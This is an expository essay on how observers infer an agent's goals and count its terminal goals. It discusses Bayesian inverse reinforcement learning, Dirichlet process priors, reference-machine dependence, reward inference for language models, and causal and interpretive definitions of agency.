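Suppose the triangle makes mistakes at a known rate of ε = 0.1. Moving left has probability 0.9 under a hypothesis that predicts "left". Under one that predicts "right", moving left is one of three possible mistakes and has probability 0.1/3. The ratio is 27, so the step gives log₂ 27 ≈ 4.75 bits of evidence, and nine such steps overcome a prior lead of 40 bits. If the triangle goes left, the hypotheses predict different moves at all four steps to the key, so this takes three runs. If it goes right, they differ only at the first two steps, because after that the key is too far away to be worth going back for even with the bonus.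 Overcoming a 40-bit lead for the hypothesis with the bonus would therefore take five runs.

These figures assume the triangle makes no mistakes on the diagnostic steps. If it errs at the assumed rate, each step provides 4.1 bits of evidence on average, and the number of steps needed rises to about ten. At an error rate of one half, a correct step provides 1.6 bits, and 26 are needed. An unknown error rate need not weaken the evidence. If a record of 100 moves contains nine diagnostic steps and every move is optimal under the bonus, equation 3 gives 55 bits of evidence for the bonus, because the other 91 moves show how rarely the triangle errs.

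The effect of the reference machine on the choice between two goals therefore depends on what the record contains. A few runs with the door open are enough to overcome a forty-bit difference between two languages, which is more than most people would expect between sensible languages in such a simple case. No number of runs with the door locked would overcome even a one-bit difference.

Even a record with obvious goals can have long stretches that don't show which goal is being pursued. In the 2018 run where the target changes, the moves from step 3 to step 19 make one balloon a less likely target but leave the others roughly equally likely. After the turn, the green balloon becomes clearly the most likely target only after the triangle has passed the entrance of the middle corridor.

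### One function or two goals

Suppose the triangle fetches the key every time, and the observer concludes that its reward is *u*₁ + *u*₂, where *u*₁ is the reward for the balloon and *u*₂ the bonus for the key. How many terminal goals has the observer attributed to the triangle?

In one language, the shortest program for this reward may compute *u*₁ and *u*₂ and add them, which looks like two goals. Another language may have an instruction for collecting objects, and its shortest program applies that instruction to a list containing the balloon and the key, which looks like the single goal of collecting. The two programs return the same number after every history, so no situation could distinguish them.

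The invariance theorem limits how much the length of the shortest program can change between two languages, but the number of goals can change far more easily. If someone adds an instruction that stands for a sum of a hundred goals, the count drops from a hundred to one, while translation between the languages adds at most the length of the instruction's definition plus a few bits. One can also split a goal at will, for instance by writing *u*₁ as ½*u*₁ + ½*u*₁.

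A better way to count is to ignore the program and list the things the system might want. For each item, the observer creates a situation in which that item no longer leads to any of the others, and checks whether the system still pursues it. This turns Dennett's "Why?" into an experiment, as in the open-door example. The count no longer depends on how anyone writes the reward function, but it does depend on the list. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* calls this the problem of granularity. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin.

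Some of these questions can be answered by experiment, for example by swapping the cheese for another piece, or feeding the mouse beforehand, and seeing whether it still runs. But each test compares only the descriptions of the goal that somebody has thought of, and a finer description is always possible. The claim that the triangle wants the key for its own sake can therefore be well supported, but the claim that it has exactly two terminal goals has to come with a list of the candidate goals.

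### Priors on the number of goals

An observer can put a prior on the number of goals and infer it from the record, rather than fixing it in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) applies this approach to a collection of trajectories that may come from several agents. The prior is a *Dirichlet process*, which sorts the trajectories into groups with one reward function each. A new trajectory joins an existing group with probability proportional to the number of trajectories already in it, or starts a new group with probability proportional to α, the *concentration parameter*.

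The expected number of groups among *N* trajectories, before anyone looks at what they contain, is

α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + *N* − 1).

For a hundred trajectories, the choice of α greatly affects this number. It has much less effect on the bits needed to put the last trajectory in its own group when the other 99 share one.

| Concentration parameter α | Expected groups among 100 trajectories | Extra bits for putting the last one in a new group |
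|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 4.3 |

Changing α from 1 to 0.1 shifts the decision about the last trajectory by 3.3 bits, which is less than the evidence from one diagnostic step. Describing the new group's reward function may take many more bits. So α matters a great deal when the goals predict similar behaviour, but very little otherwise. The 2018 switching prior has the same form. With α = 1, item *t* + 1 starts a new group with probability 1/(*t* + 1), which is that prior's probability of dropping the goal after step *t*.

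Choi and Kim tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway with three drivers who had different rewards. It found 3.1 or 3.3 groups on average, depending on the prior for the rewards. An older method, which needs an upper limit on the number of groups, found 2.2 with a limit of three and 3.1 with a limit of six.

However, these groups are not terminal goals. A driver who wants both speed and the left lane has one reward function, so they belong to one group. Choi and Kim also assume that the reward stays the same within a trajectory, so the triangle that turns towards the green balloon would need a single reward throughout. Related methods divide one trajectory into stretches and give each its own subgoal. They could find two subgoals in the example of the key and the door, the key and then the balloon, even if the triangle wants the key only as a means.

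#### When the count depends on the computation

A large collection has too many possible groupings to list, so researchers sample from the posterior with an algorithm that repeatedly revises its grouping. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) tested this on 20 trajectories in a grid of coloured objects. Half came from an agent that liked red and avoided blue, and half from one with the opposite tastes. After 300 rounds of revision, the algorithm found three groups for values of α from 1 to 5, and four for values of 7 and 10. After 500 rounds with α = 5, it found the two correct groups and put every trajectory in the right one, so the wrong counts after 300 rounds came at least partly from stopping too early. At α = 5, the expected number of groups under the prior alone is 8.5, so the data clearly outweighed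 the prior.

With a third kind of agent, one that liked black and avoided green, the algorithm often assigned trajectories to the wrong group, and no value of α that Katupilla and Lakshminath tried solved this. Because the default grid contained no blue objects, an agent that liked blue could only avoid red, and its paths overlapped with those of the agent that liked black. In another grid that had all three colours, the algorithm found three groups for a while and then kept merging two of them. They conclude that the algorithm was limited by how distinguishable the agents' behaviour was. The grids offered too few situations that would tell the agents apart.

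#### Why more data can make the count worse

A long record may not settle even the number of groups. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) take data from a single bell curve and fit a Dirichlet process mixture of bell curves with the correct width. As the data accumulate, the posterior probability that there is just one group approaches 0, when it should approach 1.

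This happens because the model can split off a few data points as an extra group with little penalty, and there are very many ways to choose them. Splitting off single points alone keeps the probability that there is one group from settling above 74 per cent. Larger groups add further weight to the wrong answer, and because the contribution of groups of size *k* shrinks only like 1/*k*, the total grows without limit. The mixture's predictions still converge on the right curve, so good predictions don't guarantee a correct count, just as they don't guarantee that the label "agent" is correct.

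*Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) extends the result to a broad class of models, including essentially all those for discrete data. Sequences of moves are discrete data, so the result is a serious concern for anyone who counts goals from them.

To avoid this problem, Miller and Harrison recommend putting a prior directly on the number of components. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that the count can converge on the true number if α is given a prior instead of a fixed value. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) extends the negative result to a wider family of priors, but also discusses a procedure that merges and discards small groups afterwards.

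*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) examines how much this inconsistency matters for samples of ordinary size. In its simulations, the Dirichlet process overcounted components only slightly when the model of each component was right. When that model was wrong, both the Dirichlet process and models with a prior on the number of components sometimes overcounted considerably. The paper cites a proof that with a wrong component model the count can grow without limit under either approach.

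A wrong model of mistakes is the more worrying problem for counting goals, because real agents don't make mistakes at random. If a player keeps making the same kind of mistake, a model that assumes random errors can fit the pattern by adding a goal. The number of attributed goals then depends partly on how wrong the model of mistakes is, and a better prior on the number of goals would not correct this.

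### Inferring the rewards of language models

Researchers have begun to apply Bayesian reward inference to language models. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximate posterior over rewards to train models. It builds on a 2021 method that, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives up crucial parts of the uncertainty to handle larger problems.

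Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) report how wide their posteriors are in *The Alignment Auditor*. They trained language models of up to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic text, using an automatic toxicity classifier as the reward. Then they tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. For each prompt, they paired a continuation from the trained model with one from the original model, and assumed that the first usually has the higher reward. They modeled the reward as a weighted sum of the numbers the language model uses to represent a text, and the posterior gives each weight a mean and a standard deviation.

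They measure the posterior's overall width by the log-determinant of its covariance, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. These sums are hard to interpret because they depend on the number of weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents a text with 2,048 numbers and Llama-3.1-8B with 4,096. If each number has one weight, the sums imply these typical (geometric mean) standard deviations.

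| Model and reward | Log-determinant | Typical standard deviation of a weight |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity, one round | −196 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity, five rounds | −897 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toxicity, five rounds | −1285 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, helpfulness, five rounds | −778 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, helpfulness, five rounds | −1184 | 0.87 |

In the five-round version, Bou and colleagues split the data into five parts and used the posterior from each part as the prior for the next. They call the drop from −196 to −897 dramatic. It means that the volume of plausible rewards shrank by a factor of about 10^152, but a typical single weight became only 16 per cent more certain. They also take the larger model's lower total to mean a tighter posterior, although its typical weight is slightly less certain than the smaller model's.

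It is also unclear how much of the narrowing comes from evidence. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts. If both versions used the same data, the difference must come from the approximation and how long the algorithm ran. The two versions were almost equally accurate at telling which of two texts came from the trained model, at 76.0 per cent for one round and 75.2 per cent for five.

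The uncertainty has practical consequences. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the average reward from the first of the five rounds, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text and became about as non-toxic as a model trained on the true reward. Many reward functions can therefore agree on most comparisons between existing texts but lead to very different outputs when a model optimises them.

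None of this measures how many of the goals are terminal. Bou and colleagues looked for one reward, which they had trained into the model themselves, and they treated each continuation of about 20 tokens as a single action. Nothing within a single action can be a means to something later, so their method cannot separate terminal goals from instrumental ones.

Mazes with many steps come closer to showing whether a goal is terminal. Arghal and colleagues tested a language model in mazes with a useless key. Nearly all its moves were optimal for reaching the goal square, so it can hardly have valued the key enough to make long detours. But most of its mistakes took it towards the key. A small bonus for keys could explain this if the model makes mistakes that add few steps more often than mistakes that add many. A habit from tasks in which keys open doors could also explain it. Placing the useless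 key at different distances from the route would help to distinguish these explanations, because a fixed bonus determines how far the model should be willing to go for the key.

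## Whether a reference machine can be singled out or done without

If one reference machine were the right one, observers would have no reason to use different languages and so reach different verdicts. Several proposals try to find such a machine, or at least to exclude machines built to favour a particular record.

### A random walk among machines

A contrived machine with a string of a million coin tosses built in needs one extra bit to emulate an ordinary universal machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to emulate the contrived one. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to use this asymmetry to measure how natural a machine is.

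The method is a random walk that starts at any universal machine and feeds it one random bit. A machine that has read a bit responds differently to the rest of its input, so it counts as a new machine, and the walk moves there. If only one of the two bits leads to another universal machine, the walk uses that bit. The hope is that the walk spends a fixed long-run share of its time at each machine (a *stationary distribution*). Machines that are easy to emulate should get large shares and contrived ones tiny shares. Averaging over all machines with these weights would then give every string a probability that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of machine.

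A simplified walk between two machines shows why this looked promising. Suppose the contrived machine has a 20-bit string built into it. The walk moves from the contrived machine to the ordinary one with probability 1/2, and back with probability 2^(−20). In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so the walk spends only about one step in 524,000 at the contrived machine.

With all universal machines included, however, Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. The proof constructs an endless chain of machines. The *i*-th machine in the chain reads *i* bits. If they are all 0, it turns into a fixed ordinary machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the chain. Every machine in the chain is universal, because a run of zeros always leads back to the ordinary one. But the walk leaves the chain with probability 1/2 at the first machine, 1/4 at the second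 and 1/8 at the third, so the probability that it never leaves is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289.

Each time the walk enters the chain at its first machine, it has at least a 29 per cent chance of never coming back. It eventually leaves every machine for good, so the long-run share of time it spends at each machine is zero.

The walk does settle down on some restricted sets of machines. In Müller's example, the observer picks a universal machine *U* and a short string, and admits only machines that start behaving like *U* whenever that string appears in the input. Random input soon contains the string, so the walk keeps returning to a single machine built from *U*. With a two-bit string, it spends at least a quarter of its time there. By picking *U*, the observer has therefore already largely chosen the reference machine.

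A stationary distribution also doesn't guarantee that contrived machines are rare. Müller proves bounds on the ratio of two machines' shares in terms of how many bits each needs to emulate the other. If a restricted set contained both the ordinary machine and the contrived one with a million tosses built in, these bounds would allow the contrived machine's share to be anywhere from almost zero to twice the ordinary machine's.

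#### Renaming the outputs

Müller also has a more general argument, based on renaming outputs. Suppose we take any set of machines on which the walk settles down and swap two output strings throughout, so that every machine that used to print one now prints the other. The machines still emulate one another exactly as before, so the new set also has a stationary distribution, with the probabilities of the two strings swapped. How the machines emulate one another gives no reason to prefer either set. Including every renamed version of every machine doesn't solve the problem, because infinitely many strings would then have the same probability, which would have to be zero.

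In physics, renaming corresponds to a choice of data format. One physicist may record the state of a gas by listing the particles' positions before their velocities, and another may do the reverse. Müller concludes that this ambiguity must defeat every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine. The same ambiguity affects goals and rules, as with the two languages that swapped the lengths of the thermostat's goal and its rule.

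Müller's argument convincingly rules out identifying a unique machine solely from how machines emulate one another. It is weaker against methods that use facts about what the strings describe, because renaming does not preserve those facts. It also leaves open how large the ambiguity is between formats that people would actually use. For example, a short program can convert a format that lists positions first into one that lists velocities first, and description lengths in the two formats cannot differ by more than the length of the conversion program. Sensible machines may therefore still agree closely.

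### Nearby machines, natural machines and background knowledge

One way to select sensible reference machines is to admit only those with short translation programs to and from a standard machine. As Leike and Hutter pointed out, this still requires choosing the standard machine, and some of their contrived machines could still pass the test.

Even if everyone accepted the standard, the boundary would be arbitrary. A row of 10,000 machines could run from one with almost none of the coin tosses built in to one with all of them, with each machine having 100 more than the one before. Short programs translate between neighbours, so any limit on translation length has to divide the row between two machines that hardly differ.

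Another hope is that simple machines, which nobody designed with a particular string in mind, agree about which strings are simple. Such agreement would be some evidence that natural machines form a real group. It would help less in comparing agents with devices, because the margin depends on how much description lengths differ, and a ranking gives only their order. Two languages may both rank a goal ahead of a rule, with lengths of 20 and 24 bits in one language and 20 and 60 in the other. The margin is then 4 bits in the first language and 40 in the second, so a slightly better record for the rule would reverse the verdict only in the first. Machines that agree about short strings may also disagree about the much longer programs that describe a planner or a neural network. Finally, someone still has to define a simple machine, for example as one with few internal states.

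An observer can instead keep any machine and put everything already known in front of the record, so that programs can refer to it. Suppose this background is a library of a billion bits. Pointing to a place in it takes 30 bits, and stating what to do with the passage might take another 10. If the library contains interpreters between two languages in both directions, translating either way then adds only 40 bits to a program. A change of language can therefore move the margin by at most 80 bits, compared with hundreds or thousands when the languages share no background.

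This clearly helps prediction. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* takes the view that, for purely practical purposes, only predictions matter, not the models behind them. But the choice between "agent" and "device" is a choice between models, and the library affects it in another way. If the library also contains a planner that knows the maze, a device needs only 40 bits to use it. When only length counts, the agent's lead can never exceed the number of bits needed to add a planner to a device, which is now at most 40. No agent verdict could then reach the 80 bits that would guarantee it would still hold under a change of language. Background knowledge brings the observers closer together, but it also reduces the largest lead that any evidence can give an agent.

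Armstrong and Mindermann's *c*-reasonable languages have a similar drawback, because the more natural the language, the smaller the simplicity advantage a person's real goal can have over a degenerate one.

### Accepting a relative verdict

Orseau and colleagues accept that their definition depends on the observer and call it relative. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measure of agency must be relative. It starts from four conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, and for each condition it looks for a commitment that the observer has to make before applying it. Together, these commitments form a *reference frame*.

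| Condition | What the observer must choose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | Where its boundary lies | A stick may belong to the person who uses it or to the surroundings |
| It is the source of its own actions | Which causes to include | A bird flaps its own wings, but a wrecking ball makes a wall fall |
| It has a goal | Which goals count as meaningful | A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees might "want" 20 degrees |
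| It adapts its behaviour | Which changes count as adapting | A fixed rule changes its output with its input, but the rule stays the same |

The reference machine belongs in the third row, because it determines which goals are simple and which are complicated. Finding the right machine would therefore leave the other choices open. The maze calculation used no reference machine, yet the margin for the straight run to the magenta balloon was 1, 9.9 or 21.7 bits depending on what the observer assumed the triangle could perceive.

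Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and they give neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof. They establish that two frames can disagree about a system, but not that plausible frames disagree about most systems, or by how much. In physics, two observers in relative motion measure different speeds for the same ball, but each can calculate what the other measures, and they agree on some other quantities. The invariance theorem provides a similar, though much cruder, relation between description lengths on different reference machines. Nobody has provided such a relation for boundaries or for standards of adaptation.

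They also leave open how to choose a frame. One possibility they mention, following Dennett, is to prefer frames that predict or explain well. The 2018 comparison calculates something close to this, but one must first choose a language and priors, which are part of the frame.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reaches a more sceptical conclusion, partly by adding a second mouse to the maze. When one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. The other mouse's best move depends on which is true, and on whether the two will compete or share. An observer has to make assumptions about all this before working out which goal explains the moves. Models in which each mouse reasons about the other quickly become too large to compute.

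*Agent or device* tests whether looking inside a system can settle the matter. It describes training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. The paper concludes that networks can pursue the same goal in so many ways that their weights do not reveal it. This experiment does not seem to support so strong a conclusion. The two tasks were different, so running each network on examples from both would probably have shown which one it had learned. The failure may only mean that raw weights are a poor place to look, and the paper acknowledges that the type of program may have caused it.

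Despite its stronger title, the paper accepts that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if people state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable cases. It objects to treating the result as a property of the system alone.

### What reasonable observers could share

A verdict may depend on the observer and still be objective enough for most purposes, if all reasonable observers reach it. Whether a tomato is red depends on eyes, but people with normal sight agree about it in daylight. This works because we can test for normal sight without asking about tomatoes. We would similarly need a way to identify reasonable observers without asking whether they think the triangle is an agent. If "reasonable" means "agrees that the triangle is an agent", reasonable observers agree by definition, and their agreement doesn't support the verdict.

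A usable definition of "reasonable observers" would have to restrict several choices. The observers would have to fix their languages before seeing the record, which excludes reference machines with the record built in. Those languages would have to be similar, perhaps differing by a single instruction. The observers would also have to treat the mistakes of agents and devices alike, agree on what the system can perceive, and avoid attributing to it beliefs such as that one wrong turn brings permanent punishment.

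Even these observers would not always agree. In the constructed run of 24 steps, several ways of treating both classes alike gave margins from 8.9 bits for the agent to 6.7 bits for the device, so the sensible verdict there is "undecided". The reply must therefore allow that verdict as well as "agent" and "device". It also makes objectivity a matter of degree, since a wider group of observers agrees on fewer verdicts.

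The restrictions also need a justification that does not come from the record. Nearly everyone would accept the justification for some of them, such as the rule against choosing a language after seeing the record. Others, such as excluding goals that merely restate a rule, are closer to a convention. That exclusion is sensible if we attribute goals to explain more than the rule does, but an observer with another purpose need not adopt it. The reply is therefore stronger for a thrown stone or a person running for a bus than for a thermostat, where people disagree about what the word "agent" is for.

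### Scoring a goal against random guessing

Several definitions of agency avoid a prior over programs altogether. MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes to it 80 per cent of the time. The hypothesis that it wants cheese allows for any level of competence, so the observer chooses the level that predicts best, which here is also 80 per cent. The average log-probability of the mouse's choice is then

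0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50 nats,

compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for guessing. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. The name refers to the model of behaviour, which is as random as it can be at each level of competence. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because the measure does not separate a goal from its opposite.

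This calculation requires no program or choice of language. But if the observer doesn't know the goal, the measure takes the highest score in some class of utility functions, so the observer has to choose the class instead. Suppose a mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time, so no utility function that depends only on getting cheese predicts its moves better than guessing, and it scores 0, the lowest possible score. If the class also contains utility functions that depend on the mouse's position, "wants to be on the left" predicts every move, and the same behaviour scores 0.69, the highest possible.

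The effect is also large in the experiments. MacDermott and colleagues used a 4-by-10 grid in which a walker has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. One policy that mixed in random moves at a rate of 0.1 scored 2.4 nats with the grid's true reward as the goal, and 26.1 when a neural network could represent any of a wide range of goals. Another test enlarged the goal region, which makes reaching it less impressive. When the region extended four squares in each direction, the best policy scored 18.9 for the true reward and 35.4 for the wider class of goals. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the true one predicted its moves better.

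In practice, the wider class can even score lower than the true reward. With a single goal square, it gave 34.3 on average, while the true reward gave 37.8. The search through the network's utility functions can stop at one that isn't the best, so the result is only a lower bound. Finding it also requires running other policies in the same environment, which an observer who has only a record cannot do.

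This measure doesn't help count terminal goals either. Suppose a decision affects a final outcome only through some intermediate state. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the decision then scores at least as high for goals about the intermediate state as for goals about the outcome. They call such intermediate states *pseudo-terminal goals*. If the mouse can affect its meal only through its position, its decision scores at least as high for goals about its position as for goals about the meal.

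### Changing what actions lead to

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, replace the comparison of explanations with an experiment. In their definition, agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse stands on ice between two squares. It reaches the square it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips to the other with probability 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

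0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these figures swap. They also swap if the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips. A mouse that learns of either change and starts choosing left is an agent with respect to the cheese. A mouse that goes on choosing right is not.

Kenton and colleagues object to the 2018 definition because a system with very few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between two options, already has such a short description that no goal can shorten it. They are right, and this is why the thermostat was a borderline case. They also object that the definition considers only what a system actually does, so it may count something as an agent because it happens to be optimal. Their example is a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is a poor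 example, since "never move" is an extremely short rule and a goal would hardly give a shorter description. But the objection does hold for systems with a long rule and a short goal. AlphaGo's policy network, for example, looks like an agent in the 2018 sense, although its weights would stay the same if the rules of Go changed.

For a system like a thermostat, the causal test depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat on the wall behaves as before, so it is not an agent. If the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its designers is an agent. A trained network with fixed weights is likewise usually not an agent, but the network together with its training process is. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple systems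 often get their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But two observers who agree on every experimental result can still disagree about whether the thermostat is an agent, because they draw the boundary differently.

The choice of variables matters too. The test distinguishes ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, from *mechanisms*, which determine how the ordinary variables depend on one another, such as how slippery the ice is. It finds an agent by checking whether the mouse's decision rule responds to changes in the other mechanisms. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't settle which variables are mechanisms. They describe essentially the same mouse with and without variables labelled as mechanisms, and the test finds an agent only in the description that has them. In a sentence that Abel and colleagues quote, Kenton and colleagues acknowledge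 the dependence on variables by calling the discovery of an agent "relative to a frame".

Still, the causal test settles some of the disagreement that an ordinary record leaves open. An experimenter can create diagnostic situations on purpose by changing the ice or moving the cheese, as when somebody opened the door to see whether the triangle still went for the key. An observer who can't intervene has to wait for them to occur.

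### Systems together with interpretations

The remaining definitions depend on whether one can consistently describe a system as having beliefs and a goal. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, call a system together with such an interpretation an agent. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which part of the situation is hidden. The interpretation assigns a belief about the hidden part to each internal state of the system. The beliefs must change according to Bayes' rule as inputs arrive, and every output must be the optimal action for the current belief.

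In one of their examples, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the interpretation reads as the probability that a hidden switch is in position 1. Suppose the number is 0.5. In the decision problem, the system's action then makes position 1 slightly less likely, at 0.45. Next the system receives an input that has probability 0.9 if the switch is in position 1 and 0.4 if it is not. Bayes' rule gives

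0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648,

and the system's own update formula also turns 0.5 into 0.648. The formula does not mention a switch, and there need not be one. The beliefs have to be consistent with each other, but they may be entirely wrong about the system's surroundings.

This test needs no prior or comparison of predictions, but its result depends on which interpretations the observer admits. Any deterministic system can pass it. The observer can let the hidden part of the problem be an exact copy of the system's internal state, treat the system as certain of that state, and set the reward to 1 for the output the system actually gives in that state and 0 for any other. The beliefs then update correctly and every output is optimal, so the interpretation passes both checks. Keeping thermostats and alarm clocks from passing this way would require excluding such problems,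 and Biehl and Virgo give no rule for doing so. They aimed to define consistency, and they note that other choices would lead to other notions of an agent.

McGregor and colleagues consider only outward behaviour, and their theorem that every system is optimal for some goal and set of beliefs raises the same difficulty. A correct attribution of beliefs can also look strange in their framework, where a goal is an event that the system tries to bring about at least once. Suppose a first step succeeds with probability 0.9 and leads to room X, and otherwise fails and leads to room Y. The system can't tell the rooms apart. Success at the second step requires action A in room X or action B in room Y. The optimal choice is always B, because in room X the system has already achieved its goal. An observer who inferred beliefs from this behaviour could conclude that the system is sure it is in room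 Y, although room X is nine times as likely.

The class of possible behaviours also matters. Without limits on what a system can do, random behaviour is never the only optimal one. With limits, it can be. Suppose a driver must go straight on at one junction and turn at the next, but cannot tell the junctions apart or remember passing one. Always turning fails, as does never turning. Turning with probability *p* at each junction succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at a quarter when *p* is one half. Tossing a fair coin is therefore the single best policy for such a driver. So whether a coin-tossing system can be uniquely optimal for a goal depends on which abilities the observer assumes it lacks. McGregor and colleagues make the same point with a problem of this type, the *absent-minded driver*.

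McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to say that one permissible interpretation is better than another. It permits explaining every deterministic system as believing that it must do exactly what it does or fail, though they doubt that this explanation is ever useful. They suspect that the answer lies in the limits on what real systems can compute and remember. Another option is to prefer interpretations with short descriptions, but the observer would then need a language in which to measure their length.
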